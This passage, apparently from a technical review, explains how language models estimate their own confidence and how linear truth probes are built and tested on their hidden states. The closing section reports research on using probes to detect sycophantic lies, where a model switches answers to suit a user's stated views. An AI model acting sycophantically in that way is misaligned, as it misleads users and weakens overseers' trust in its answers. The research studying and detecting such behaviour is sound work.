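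More reasoning does not reliably improve self-assessment. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103 and the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 0.367. Some of these differences may reflect accuracy rather than self-assessment, because a model that is nearly always right can get a good Brier score by always stating high confidence.

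*Beyond Calibration* (2026) asked models for their confidence before and after they solved each problem. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on logic problems, ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, and AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695. Working through a problem made its confidence less informative. On trivia, calibration was better and changed less.

Models can also express confidence in words, but the words have no fixed numerical meaning. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected the values that people assign to 115 expressions, from 0 for "impossible" to 0.99 for "definite". Models tended to say "possible" when they were much more certain than a person using the word would be. When the researchers converted GPT-4o's expressions to numbers using the human values, the scores predicted errors better than semantic entropy did on science questions, but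 worse than chance on GSM8K. Fitting new values to each model's record of right and wrong answers improved the results. Another solution is to define the terms in advance. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) defines "Likely" as 0.6 to 0.7 and "Almost certain" as 0.9 to 1.

### Training a model to state better numbers

Stated confidence can improve if training rewards accurate numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, adapted the Brier score for this purpose. The model answers a question and is about to write a whole number from 0 to 100 as its confidence. Let qᵢ be the probability it gives to the number i, rescaled so that the 101 probabilities sum to one, and let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. The loss is

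ℓ(q, y) = Σ qᵢ × (y − i/100)², over i from 0 to 100

Suppose that answers of a certain kind are correct with probability η. Always stating the confidence p then gives an expected loss of

η(1 − p)² + (1 − η)p² = (p − η)² + η(1 − η)

The second term does not depend on p, so the best choice is the number closest to η. At η = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, and stating 99% gives 0.294. Choosing between 60% and 80% at random gives 0.22, so the model does best by putting all its probability on "70". Training requires answers marked as correct or incorrect, but it does not require target confidences.

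Li and colleagues trained three open models on HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.480 to 0.041 on new HotpotQA questions and from 0.190 to 0.039 on TriviaQA. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, it fell only from 0.377 to 0.196. Qwen2.5 7B improved less, with its average ECE over five datasets falling from 0.378 to 0.287. The best possible numbers for the training questions follow from the mathematical argument, but there is no guarantee that a model will learn them or be calibrated on other subjects.

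A long answer needs a separate number for each claim. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained models to write a list of claims with a confidence for each, using a method called CURE. It has three stages:

1. The model learns the format from examples with corrected confidence scores, then practises writing claims that are relevant and checkable.
2. It trains on pairs of responses that make the same claims with different confidence scores, and learns to prefer the one whose scores better match the verdicts on the claims.
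3. Reinforcement learning rewards correct claims. This reward applies only to the words of the claims, so it does not directly train the confidence scores.

Rewarding correct claims and accurate confidence separately matters because Liu and Wang found that a single reward for both made the model overconfident. As more of its claims became correct, high confidence was usually rewarded, and about 95% of its confidence scores rose above 0.9. The reward also applied to whole responses that made different claims, so differences in factual accuracy outweighed differences in calibration.

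Training Llama 3.1 8B with CURE raised the share of correct claims from 74.5% to 90.2% on LongFact and from 45.7% to 65.9% on biographies. Compared with scores based on the original model's token probabilities, the trained model's confidence scores were better at separating correct claims from incorrect ones on LongFact (AUROC rose from 0.591 to 0.669) but slightly worse on biographies (AUROC fell from 0.691 to 0.676). Calibration error (ECE) on biographies also rose, from 0.124 to 0.189. Liu and Wang attribute the original model's better calibration there to its uniformly low scores, which matched its low accuracy.

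### Do the answers behave like probabilities?

Suppose a model gives "Canberra is the capital of Australia" a P(True) of 0.9 and the same claim about Sydney 0.2. At most one of these claims is true, so their probabilities cannot sum to more than 1, but the two scores sum to 1.1. At least one score must be wrong as a probability, and a researcher can tell this without knowing which city is the capital.

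Wang and Stengel-Eskin looked for such conflicts in Qwen3 8B. For each of 1,000 trivia questions, they generated ten candidate answers and asked the model about each one separately, giving less weight to answers that overlapped. The weighted total of the model's probabilities often exceeded 1, and was higher on average for questions the model had answered wrongly. They attribute this to suggestibility, meaning that a model with little information about a subject is more likely to accept a claim after seeing it in the prompt. Asking about all the candidates in one prompt would hide the problem, because the model could give numbers that sum to 1.

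DINCO divides a claim's P(True) by the total P(True) for the claim and its rivals whenever that total exceeds 1. In the example, Canberra's score becomes 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. DINCO then averages this score with the share of sampled answers that match the claim. If 60% of the sampled answers are Canberra, the final score is 0.71.

On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions designed to be hard for leading models, the results were:

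| Score | GPT-4.1: ECE | GPT-4.1: AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash: ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.547 | 0.644 | 0.409 | 0.617 |
| P(True), divided by the total | 0.164 | 0.729 | 0.105 | 0.662 |
| Share of samples that agree | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |
| DINCO | 0.089 | 0.786 | 0.088 | 0.762 |
| Likelihood of the answer | 0.263 | 0.800 | 0.098 | 0.773 |

Dividing by the total removed most of P(True)'s calibration error. Plain likelihood still ranked the answers about as well as DINCO, probably because short answers such as names and dates have few alternative wordings.

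Recent models are more coherent when the prompt contains the relevant facts. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) gave seven models invented records and asked for related probabilities in separate requests. Every model's probabilities for a claim and its negation, or for a full set of rival possibilities, typically summed to within 0.02 of 1.

A harder test used the law of total probability. In one item, a newspaper has a 0.258 chance of being careful, and a factory's chance of closing is 0.114 if the newspaper is careful and 0.374 if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must then be

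0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307

Potash compared each model's direct estimate with the figure implied by its other answers. The average difference was 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the average difference was equivalent to about 9 percentage points near 50%.

Rewording the questions tested whether these differences were stable. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 were equally incoherent on average, but GLM's discrepancies mostly varied with the wording, so averaging over several wordings would reduce them. Many of Gemini's persisted when the questions were reworded. In all seven models, larger discrepancies went with larger errors, partly because two estimates that are far apart cannot both be close to the truth.

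Probabilities should also change appropriately with new evidence. *From Evidence to Belief* (Kim, Kim and Thorne, 2025) found that correct evidence raised the stated confidence of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. But misleading explanations for maths problems also raised GPT-3.5's average confidence, from 0.74 to 0.93, while its accuracy fell from 8% to 2%. The model may have changed its answers to fit the explanations, so the rise was not necessarily incoherent, but it shows that misleading evidence can raise confidence as readily as correct evidence.

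Coherent scores can still be inaccurate. A model that gives Sydney 0.9 and Canberra 0.1 as the capital of Australia satisfies the sum rule but is wrong. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats coherence as necessary but not sufficient for attributing beliefs to a model.

### Is checking easier than answering?

The case for self-evaluation is that recognising a correct answer may be easier than producing one. For example, multiplying two numbers to check a proposed factorisation is easier than finding the factors. The improvement with model size that Kadavath and colleagues found fits this idea. Checking an answer also seems to draw on somewhat different information from producing one. In the trivia experiment with Qwen3 8B, Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that the candidate with the highest likelihood also had the highest P(True) on only 592 of 1,000 questions.

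The argument against asking a model to check its own claim is that the same gap in its knowledge can cause both the error and its approval. A model that has learned that Sydney is Australia's capital will write "Sydney" and then accept it. The model can't work out a capital city from the question, as it could a factorisation, so without outside sources it can only check the answer against the same learned information.

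*Verification Mirage* (2026) tested for this on medical questions about images. Six models judged the same set of wrong answers, some of them their own, without being told which model had written each one. A judge's odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own, after adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. At those odds, a model that would accept 30% of comparable errors by others would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

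Models can also have trouble judging their own work in mathematics. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which has models check difficult proofs step by step, Gemini 2.5 Pro was worst at finding errors in its own solutions. It also accepted 93% of the correct steps in its own solutions, compared with 85% in GPT-5's, so part of the difference came from being more lenient towards its own work.

A model can still catch some errors. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) gave a model wrong answers that it had not produced. The model replaced 75% of the most plausible answers, 93% of the less plausible ones and 99% of those unrelated to the question. A model's own errors tend to be plausible, which makes them the hardest to detect.

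Asking a model whether its own answer is true can be less informative than using its stated confidence. For questions about tables, *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) found that P(True) had an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.61 across three models. For Gemini, P(True) had an AUROC of 0.507, compared with 0.812 for stated confidence.

Training can make a model better at checking its own answers. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) trained small models to judge their own solutions to reasoning problems, and they became much better at finding errors, including those of another model. Training models to produce solutions barely improved their ability to find errors. Training in checking can help a model use its knowledge better, but cannot by itself supply a fact the model never learned.

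## How is a truth direction found in a model's hidden states?

P(True) and stated confidence both depend on what a model would write about a claim. A truth probe instead classifies a statement using the hidden state the model computes while reading it. If the probe is linear, its weights define a truth direction, and a statement's score depends on how far its hidden state lies along that direction.

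### Building a probe

A linear probe takes four steps to build and use:

1. Collect statements with known truth values, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false).
2. Run the model on each statement and record the hidden state, h, at one layer and one token.
3. Subtract the average hidden state, μ, from each, and fit a weight vector, w, that separates the true statements from the false ones.
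4. For a new statement, project its hidden state onto w and pass the result through a sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, write the last step as

p = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Finding a truth direction does not change the language model. Researchers usually record the hidden state at the last token, because only that state is computed from the whole statement. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, use the closing full stop. They found that hidden states at the last word sometimes reflected the word itself, so all statements ending in "China" clustered together.

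The best layer for finding a truth direction varies with the kind of claim. Poulis and colleagues found that true and false statements became separable in early to middle layers for simple facts, but only in later layers for arithmetic. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) choose the layer where true and false statements lie furthest apart relative to the variation within each group, which is layer 12 in the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B.

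A probe with thousands of weights can fit many patterns, so its separation of true and false statements might come from fitting the probe rather than from the model. Bao and colleagues tested this by replacing Llama 3.1 8B's weights with random numbers. Four types of probe then had AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.58 on new statements about animals, compared with 1.0 for the trained model, so the information came from the model's training.

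### Two ways to fit the weights

Logistic regression chooses the weights that make the known labels most probable. The difference-of-means method simply subtracts the average hidden state of the false statements from that of the true ones:

w = μ_true − μ_false

The two can give different directions. Suppose hidden states have only two components. Being true adds (1, 0) to the hidden state of a statement about a city, and being false adds (−1, 0). A famous city also adds (2, 2), and an obscure one adds (−2, −2).

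| Statement | Hidden state | Projection onto (2, 0) | Projection onto (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, famous city | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| True, obscure city | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| False, famous city | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| False, obscure city | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The true statements' hidden states average (1, 0) and the false ones' average (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0). Adding (2, 0) to a false statement's hidden state gives exactly that of its true counterpart. But as a classifier, this direction gets two of the four statements wrong, because fame also moves hidden states along it. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), along which fame has no effect, and classifies all four correctly. However, adding a multiple of (1, −1) to a false statement's hidden state never produces that of its true counterpart.

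Marks and Tegmark therefore prefer the difference of means for finding how a model represents truth. When the test statements are of the same kind as the training statements, they also multiply the direction by the inverse of the data's covariance matrix, which corrects for features like fame. With unlimited data, this gives the same direction as logistic regression if true and false statements vary in the same way.

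### Statements on six topics

*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives a reason to expect a model to represent truth. After "The sun orbits the Earth", a text is likely to explain that this is an old misconception, so recognising the falsehood helps the model predict what comes next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) reports a similar effect in small networks. They first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which improved their predictions.

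Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 statements about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. For most topics, they made a false statement by taking a value from another row of a reference table, as in "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 34". Their classifier is a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it doesn't define a single direction. They trained it on five topics and tested it on the sixth.

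Half the statements were true. Average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7B, a 2022 model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B. For Llama 2, it ranged from 69% on chemical elements to 92% on cities. OPT reached only 54% when shown a few labelled examples and asked whether each statement was true.

The probe was also much less sensitive to length than likelihood. OPT gave "H2O is water, which is essential for humans" a likelihood about 400,000 times lower than "Humans don't need water", but the probe scored the first statement 0.90 and the second 0.03. Unusual wording could still cause errors. "Kevin Durant is a basketball player" scored 0.99, but the same claim with the rare word "basketeer" scored 0.05.

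### Testing whether the direction matters to the model

A probe can detect information that the model never uses. Marks and Tegmark looked for causal evidence in Llama 2 models, using simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

"The Geometry of Truth" first used a method called patching to find which hidden states affect a model's verdict on a statement. The prompt contained two labelled examples and then "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". The paper replaced the prompt's hidden states one at a time with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true, and measured how far the model's verdict moved towards "TRUE". Apart from those at the city's name and just before the verdict, the hidden states that mattered were at the end of the statement, so the probes were trained there.

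These probes transferred across quite different topics. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, probes trained only on number comparisons correctly classified over 95% of Spanish translations. The probes also detected more than whether text was probable. Truth and probability can conflict. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", the model's most probable country is France, which makes the statement false. On some datasets with this conflict, probes trained to separate probable from improbable text did worse than chance.

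For the causal test, the researchers added the truth direction to the hidden states of false statements, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and again read the model's verdict. Let D be the average of P("TRUE") − P("FALSE"). The effect of adding the direction is

effect = (D_false, shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false)

An effect of 0 means the verdicts did not change, and 1 means the model treated the shifted false statements just like true ones. If D is −0.8 for false statements, 0.8 for true ones and 0.56 for shifted false ones, the effect is 1.36/1.6, or 0.85. The table shows results on Spanish translations for directions learned from statements about cities and their negations.

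| Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |

The difference of means had much larger effects in the smaller model, as the example with famous cities suggests, although the two methods classified these statements about equally well. But the test is not specific to truth. In the 13B model, a difference-of-means direction learned from probable and improbable text had effects of 0.70 and 0.54, perhaps because true Spanish translations are also much more probable than false ones.

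### Truth and negation

Probes trained only on affirmative statements often fail on statements containing "not". Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain this with two directions instead of one. A general direction, t_G, separates true from false in every statement. A second direction, t_P, also separates them, but it reverses when the statement is negated:

h ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ s t_P

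Here τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and s is 1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. True statements therefore separate from false ones along t_G + t_P when they are affirmative and along t_G − t_P when they are negated.

Suppose the general truth direction t_G is (1, 0), the polarity-sensitive direction t_P is (0, 1), and the mean μ is zero. A probe trained on affirmative statements learns the direction (1, 1). True negated statements lie at (1, −1) and false ones at (−1, 1), so both project to 0 and the probe performs at chance on them. If t_P is (0, 2) instead, the probe learns (1, 2). True negated statements then project to −3 and false ones to +3, so the probe misclassifies all of them. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements cancels t_P and leaves t_G.

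*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the TTPD classifier, which finds a truth direction by least squares and uses logistic regression to find a second direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It then combines the projections onto both directions in a sigmoid.

TTPD classified 94% of simple statements correctly. Bürger and colleagues trained it only on such statements, but they report that it was also about 94% accurate on 52 realistic scenarios in which a model may lie. In the first version of *Truth is Universal*, ordinary logistic regression was 79% accurate on these scenarios, with a margin of error of 8 points.

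The two-dimensional description may fit only some of a model's layers. Poulis and colleagues measured how much of the truth-related variation in Llama 3.1 8B each direction explains. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% and t_G about 10%, and probes trained on affirmative statements misclassified almost all negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each direction explained about 33%. By the middle layers, t_G dominated, and the same kind of probe worked well on negated statements. More capable models also seem to represent truth more consistently. Bao and colleagues tested probes trained on affirmative statements on negated ones across six topics. The probes did better than chance on all six topics in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, but on none in Llama 2 7B. Researchers still disagree about how widely truth directions transfer, according to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*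 (2026).

### Finding a direction without labels

Labelled statements are hard to get for questions that people cannot answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method that needs no labels. It relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

For each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", CCS creates a contrast pair, one text that answers "Yes" and one that answers "No". The most obvious difference between their hidden states is the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average of all the "Yes" states from each "Yes" state, and does the same for the "No" states. A linear probe with a sigmoid then gives each text a probability, p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No". Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

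consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, so on its own it would allow the probe to output 0.5 for every statement. The confidence loss penalises this, but on its own it would allow the probe to output 0 for every statement. If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the losses are 0.01 and 0.04, a total of 0.05. If both are 0.5, the total is 0.25. The final probability of "Yes" is the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which is 0.85 in the first case.

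The losses do not determine which end of the direction means "true", because a probe that gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.1 has the same loss as one that gives "Yes" 0.1 and "No" 0.9. Burns and colleagues used whichever reading was more accurate on each test set, which can only raise the reported accuracy. The losses also do not refer to truth, so another feature that differs between the two halves of each pair could satisfy them.

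On ten datasets, including film reviews and questions about passages, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models. Choosing the more probable answer, after adjusting the probabilities so that each answer was chosen half the time, gave 67.2%. Logistic regression trained on the hidden states with labels reached 83.7%, so CCS still missed much of the information in them.

CCS also stayed accurate when the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. With UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, the accuracy of the model's outputs fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%. Two other results weaken this evidence of hidden knowledge. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the models' outputs, so the unfamiliar format may have caused the drop. When CCS used hidden states from the part of the model that generates the answer, its accuracy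 also fell, from 81.0% to 73.5%.

### True statements and correct answers

The probes above classify statements that somebody else wrote, but users more often want to know whether the model's own answer is correct. A probe for answer correctness is trained on one model's answers, labelled right or wrong, so its labels depend on the model, whereas "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is false whichever model is given it. The probe can therefore succeed partly by recognising questions that the model tends to get wrong, as P(IK) does.

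Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes of this second kind on four Mistral and Llama models. They found that the choice of token matters a great deal in ordinary, wordy answers, because information about truth is concentrated at the exact answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city...". They used another model call to extract the exact answer. The table gives AUROCs for Mistral 7B Instruct on trivia, maths and Winobias, a test of common-sense reasoning.

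| Score | TriviaQA | Winobias | Maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest logit in the exact answer | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.71 |
| P(True) | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 |
| Probe at the last token of the response | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Probe at the exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The probe at the end of the question uses a hidden state from before the answer, yet it did better than P(True) on all three tasks. A correctness probe must therefore largely detect how likely the model is to answer that question correctly. The probe at the exact answer scored higher, so the hidden state there also contains information about the answer itself.

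To test this directly, Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and had the probe choose one. Since all the answers are to the same question, the probe cannot use the question's difficulty to choose between them. Its choices were more accurate than greedy decoding or a majority vote. The gain reached 30 to 40 percentage points in some groups of questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. Orgad and colleagues conclude that a model can encode the correct answer and still consistently write a wrong one. But the probe learned from labelled answers to similar questions, so some of the improvement may come from those labels.

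Other probes predicted how the model's answers to a trivia question would vary. Their AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for questions where the model mostly repeated one wrong answer. Semantic entropy probes also detect variation among answers.

The two targets overlap. Bao and colleagues trained probes on simple factual statements and found that the probes could also help filter out wrong answers to questions.

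### Choosing answers by a correctness direction

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, use a difference of means to answer multiple-choice questions. From 50 questions with known answers, they compute

d = average of [h(Q, correct answer) − mean of h(Q, wrong answers)]

Here h(Q, A) is the hidden state at the end of a question followed by an answer, rescaled to length one. For a new question, the method projects the hidden state for each option onto d and picks the option with the highest value. This takes one pass through the model per option and no text generation. *LUMOS* uses Azaria and Mitchell's classifier to choose between options in a similar way.

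Subtracting the hidden states for wrong answers is essential. When Armstrong and colleagues instead subtracted the hidden state for the question with no answer, Qwen2.5 1.5B got 35% of the science questions in ARC-Challenge right, compared with 61% when they subtracted those for wrong answers. Subtracting the question alone gave a direction that mostly captured the effect of adding any answer at all.

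Choosing answers by length-normalised likelihood gave the same model an accuracy of 41%. The correctness direction raised accuracy from 48% to 80% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 46% to 59% for Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, a direction learned from 50 of the benchmark's own questions raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 29% to 80%. These comparisons probably overstate the method's advantage, because competition between wordings makes likelihood less accurate, and likelihood does badly on questions designed around popular misconceptions. Logistic regression on the same examples came within about two points of the difference of means.

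The direction worked less well as a score for single answers. On ARC-Challenge with Qwen2.5 1.5B, its AUROC was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for likelihood. It did not help with free text. When the method chose among five generated answers to each TriviaQA question, accuracy was 35.3%, compared with 36.0% for greedy decoding and 46.7% for a perfect choice among the five. Armstrong and colleagues attribute this to the difference in format between short answer options and full sentences.

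### What a probe's output means as a probability

The sigmoid makes every output look like a probability, but the output's meaning depends on the training data. An output of 0.8 is an estimate that a statement has an 80% chance of being labeled "true" in a collection like the one used for training. Azaria and Mitchell usually gave a statement that label if it agreed with a reference table, while Orgad and colleagues gave it to a model's answer that matched a reference answer.

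The share of true statements matters too. Let π₀ be that share in training and π the share among the statements a user wants to check. If true statements look the same in both collections, and so do false ones, Bayes' rule gives the corrected odds:

odds = p/(1 − p) × π/(1 − π) × (1 − π₀)/π₀

A score of 0.8 from a probe trained on equal numbers of true and false statements corresponds to odds of 4 to 1 that a statement is true. If 90% of the new statements are true, the odds become 36 to 1 and the probability rises to 0.97. If 20% are true, the odds are even and the probability is 0.5.

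The length of the weight vector also affects the output. In the example with famous cities, the weights (1, −1) give each true statement 0.73, while (3, −3) give it 0.95. Both rank the statements identically. When a logistic probe separates its training data perfectly, scaling up its weights always improves the fit, so its confidence depends on when training stops or on a penalty for large weights. The difference-of-means method doesn't fit the length of its vector to the labels. Burns and colleagues left the calibration of CCS to future work.

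Azaria and Mitchell found that a new kind of text can distort a probe's scores even when the share of true statements stays the same. They had OPT write 245 factual sentences, 49% of which were true, about the same share as in the training data. Their probes classified about 70% of the sentences as true. The best threshold was between 0.81 and 0.91, depending on the layer. Raising the threshold from 0.5 increased accuracy from 64% to 71% at the best layer, but finding the right threshold required labels for some of the new sentences.

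## What do truth probes respond to besides truth?

A probe learns whatever pattern in the hidden states best predicts its training labels. If the true training statements all share some other property that the false ones lack, we cannot tell from the labels whether the probe has learned truth or that property. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) compare this to an image classifier trained on cows in grass and camels on sand, which may learn the background instead of the animal and then label a cow on sand as a camel.

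They argue that truth probes are especially prone to responding to something other than truth, because researchers can label only statements whose truth is settled. Nearly all the true ones are also commonly believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties instead of truth would pass the usual tests. To tell it from a truth probe, researchers need statements that are true but lack the property, or that are false but have it.

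### Sentence polarity

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes for LLaMA 30B, a 2023 model from Meta, and tested them on negated sentences such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these sentences were true. The ranges in the table cover three layers of the model.

| Subject | Accuracy on affirmative statements | Accuracy on negated statements | Accuracy on negated statements after training on negations from the other subject |
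|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | 81–83% | 37–41% | 53–60% |
| Companies | 72–77% | 43–56% | 57–63% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have classified only about 18% of the negated facts correctly, so these probes responded to the word, but not enough. In the last column, accuracy was only slightly better than chance even though the training data also included the affirmative version of every test statement.

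The polarity-sensitive direction described in *Truth is Universal* would produce errors of this kind. Poulis and colleagues found that this direction dominates the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Their probes from layers 4 to 10 classified new affirmative statements almost perfectly, but had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. Testing a probe only on statements like those in its training data would therefore not reveal this failure.

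Levinstein and Herrmann used the model's last layers, not the early ones, so depth does not explain their results. Bao and colleagues found that their probes worked better on negation in more capable models, and they attribute the failure to the language model rather than the probing method. However, they counted any result better than chance as success, which is a weak standard.

### Familiar wording

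Unusual wording can also mislead a probe, as when the rare word "basketeer" made a true statement about a basketball player look false. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested whether such errors come from the probe or from the hidden states. They added typos and stray punctuation to statements, translated them into French and Spanish, and reordered them in the style of Yoda ("Much to learn, you still have"). They then trained new probes on the altered statements. Misspellings are not new to a probe trained on misspelt text, so a drop in its AUROC means that the hidden states themselves separate true from false less clearly.

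A linear probe, a non-linear probe and P(True) all had AUROCs of at least 0.96 on Azaria and Mitchell's original statements with Llama 3.1 8B. All three AUROCs fell as the alterations raised the text's perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts it. Haller and colleagues summarised each decline as a standardised slope, with more negative values meaning a faster fall. The slope was −0.64 for P(True), compared with −0.43 and −0.46 for the two probes. On questions from the MMLU exam, the non-linear probe's slope was −1.76. The decline also occurred on questions that the model answered correctly in their ordinary form.

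Haller and colleagues use perplexity to estimate how far a text is from the model's training data. They checked this on OLMo, whose training data is public, and found that perplexity closely tracked how often a statement's word sequences appeared in that data. Some of the decline in probe accuracy may occur simply because a typo in a name can leave the model unable to tell whom a statement is about. Either way, a truth probe does not completely remove the influence of likelihood. If a true claim is worded in an improbable way, the hidden state contains less usable information about its truth.

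### The kind of task

A probe that works on one task often fails on another. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues trained probes to recognise a model's correct answers on seven tasks, including trivia, biology and maths (*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, 2025). In Qwen2.5 7B, probes trained on one factual recall task also worked on others, but the biology and maths probes mostly worked only on their own subjects.

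Azizian and colleagues compared the probes' directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. It was below 0.5 for most pairs of tasks, but above 0.7 between TriviaQA and another set of general questions. "Orthogonal" is a slight exaggeration, since a cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. But the probes also had little overlap when they were forced to use as few of the hidden state's 3,584 components as possible, with most pairs sharing less than 15% of their components.

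Even probes trained on six tasks did much worse on a seventh than a probe trained on that task, and no weighted sum of the directions learned separately from the six tasks matched that probe either. This may be partly because the labels record whether the model answered correctly. Failing to recall a name and making a mistake in arithmetic are different kinds of error, and the hidden states that precede them may have little in common.

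The amount of computation needed to check a statement affects how early true and false versions become separable, even when someone else wrote the statement. Poulis and colleagues tested statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." True and false versions became separable only in late layers, as with arithmetic. When the list had just two cities, they became separable much earlier, presumably because the model could check both facts without counting.

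*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* replies that a failure to transfer does not prove that a general truth direction is missing. Its experiments used five kinds of statement:

- definitional ("A triangle has three sides")
- empirical ("Water boils at 100°C at sea level")
- logical (inferences such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C")
- fictional ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor")
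- ethical ("I told the jury the correct information")

In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four.

The reply also criticises cosine similarity as a way to compare probes. Hidden states vary a great deal in a few directions and hardly at all in most others, and a difference between two probes has no effect where the hidden states do not vary. The proposed alternative, Mahalanobis cosine similarity, weights each direction by the variation in the test data:

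similarity = (w_A · Σw_B) / √[(w_A · Σw_A) × (w_B · Σw_B)]

Here w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states. Suppose the weights are (1, 2) and (1, −2), and the hidden states have a variance of 100 in the first component and 1 in the second. The weighted cosine is (100 − 4)/(100 + 4), or 0.92, and the probes would classify most statements alike. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 4)/5, or −0.6, which wrongly suggests that they disagree. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

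This is a good reason to distrust the low cosines that Azizian and colleagues report, but it does not explain the drop in AUROC on new tasks. The two papers also agree more than their titles suggest. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, one probe trained on all the datasets did well on each of them. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe trained on all seven tasks was only slightly worse than seven separate ones. Both results show that a single direction can work for many tasks included in training, but not that it will work on a new one.

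### The answer the prompt calls for

Probes trained on the five kinds of statement failed on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One tests sycophancy, defined as changing an answer to suit the user. The researchers asked the model a science question on its own, then asked it again with a biography of a user who had, for example, a doctorate in mathematics and favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie.

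Post-training seems to make sycophantic lies harder to detect. Probes trained on other kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic answers in the base version of Llama 70B and 0.62 in the chat version.

The other dataset puts true and false statements after the instruction "Pretend you're a dishonest person making statements about the world". A false statement obeys this instruction, so the researchers count the true statements as lies. With these labels, a probe that responded only to literal truth would have an AUROC near 0, and one that responded only to whether the model obeyed the instruction would have an AUROC near 1. A result of 0.55 suggests a mixture of the two, or neither. The probe trained on all the datasets does well on this one too, so it cannot be a detector of literal truth. It must respond to something closer to honesty in context, which is less useful for judging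 whether a claim is correct.

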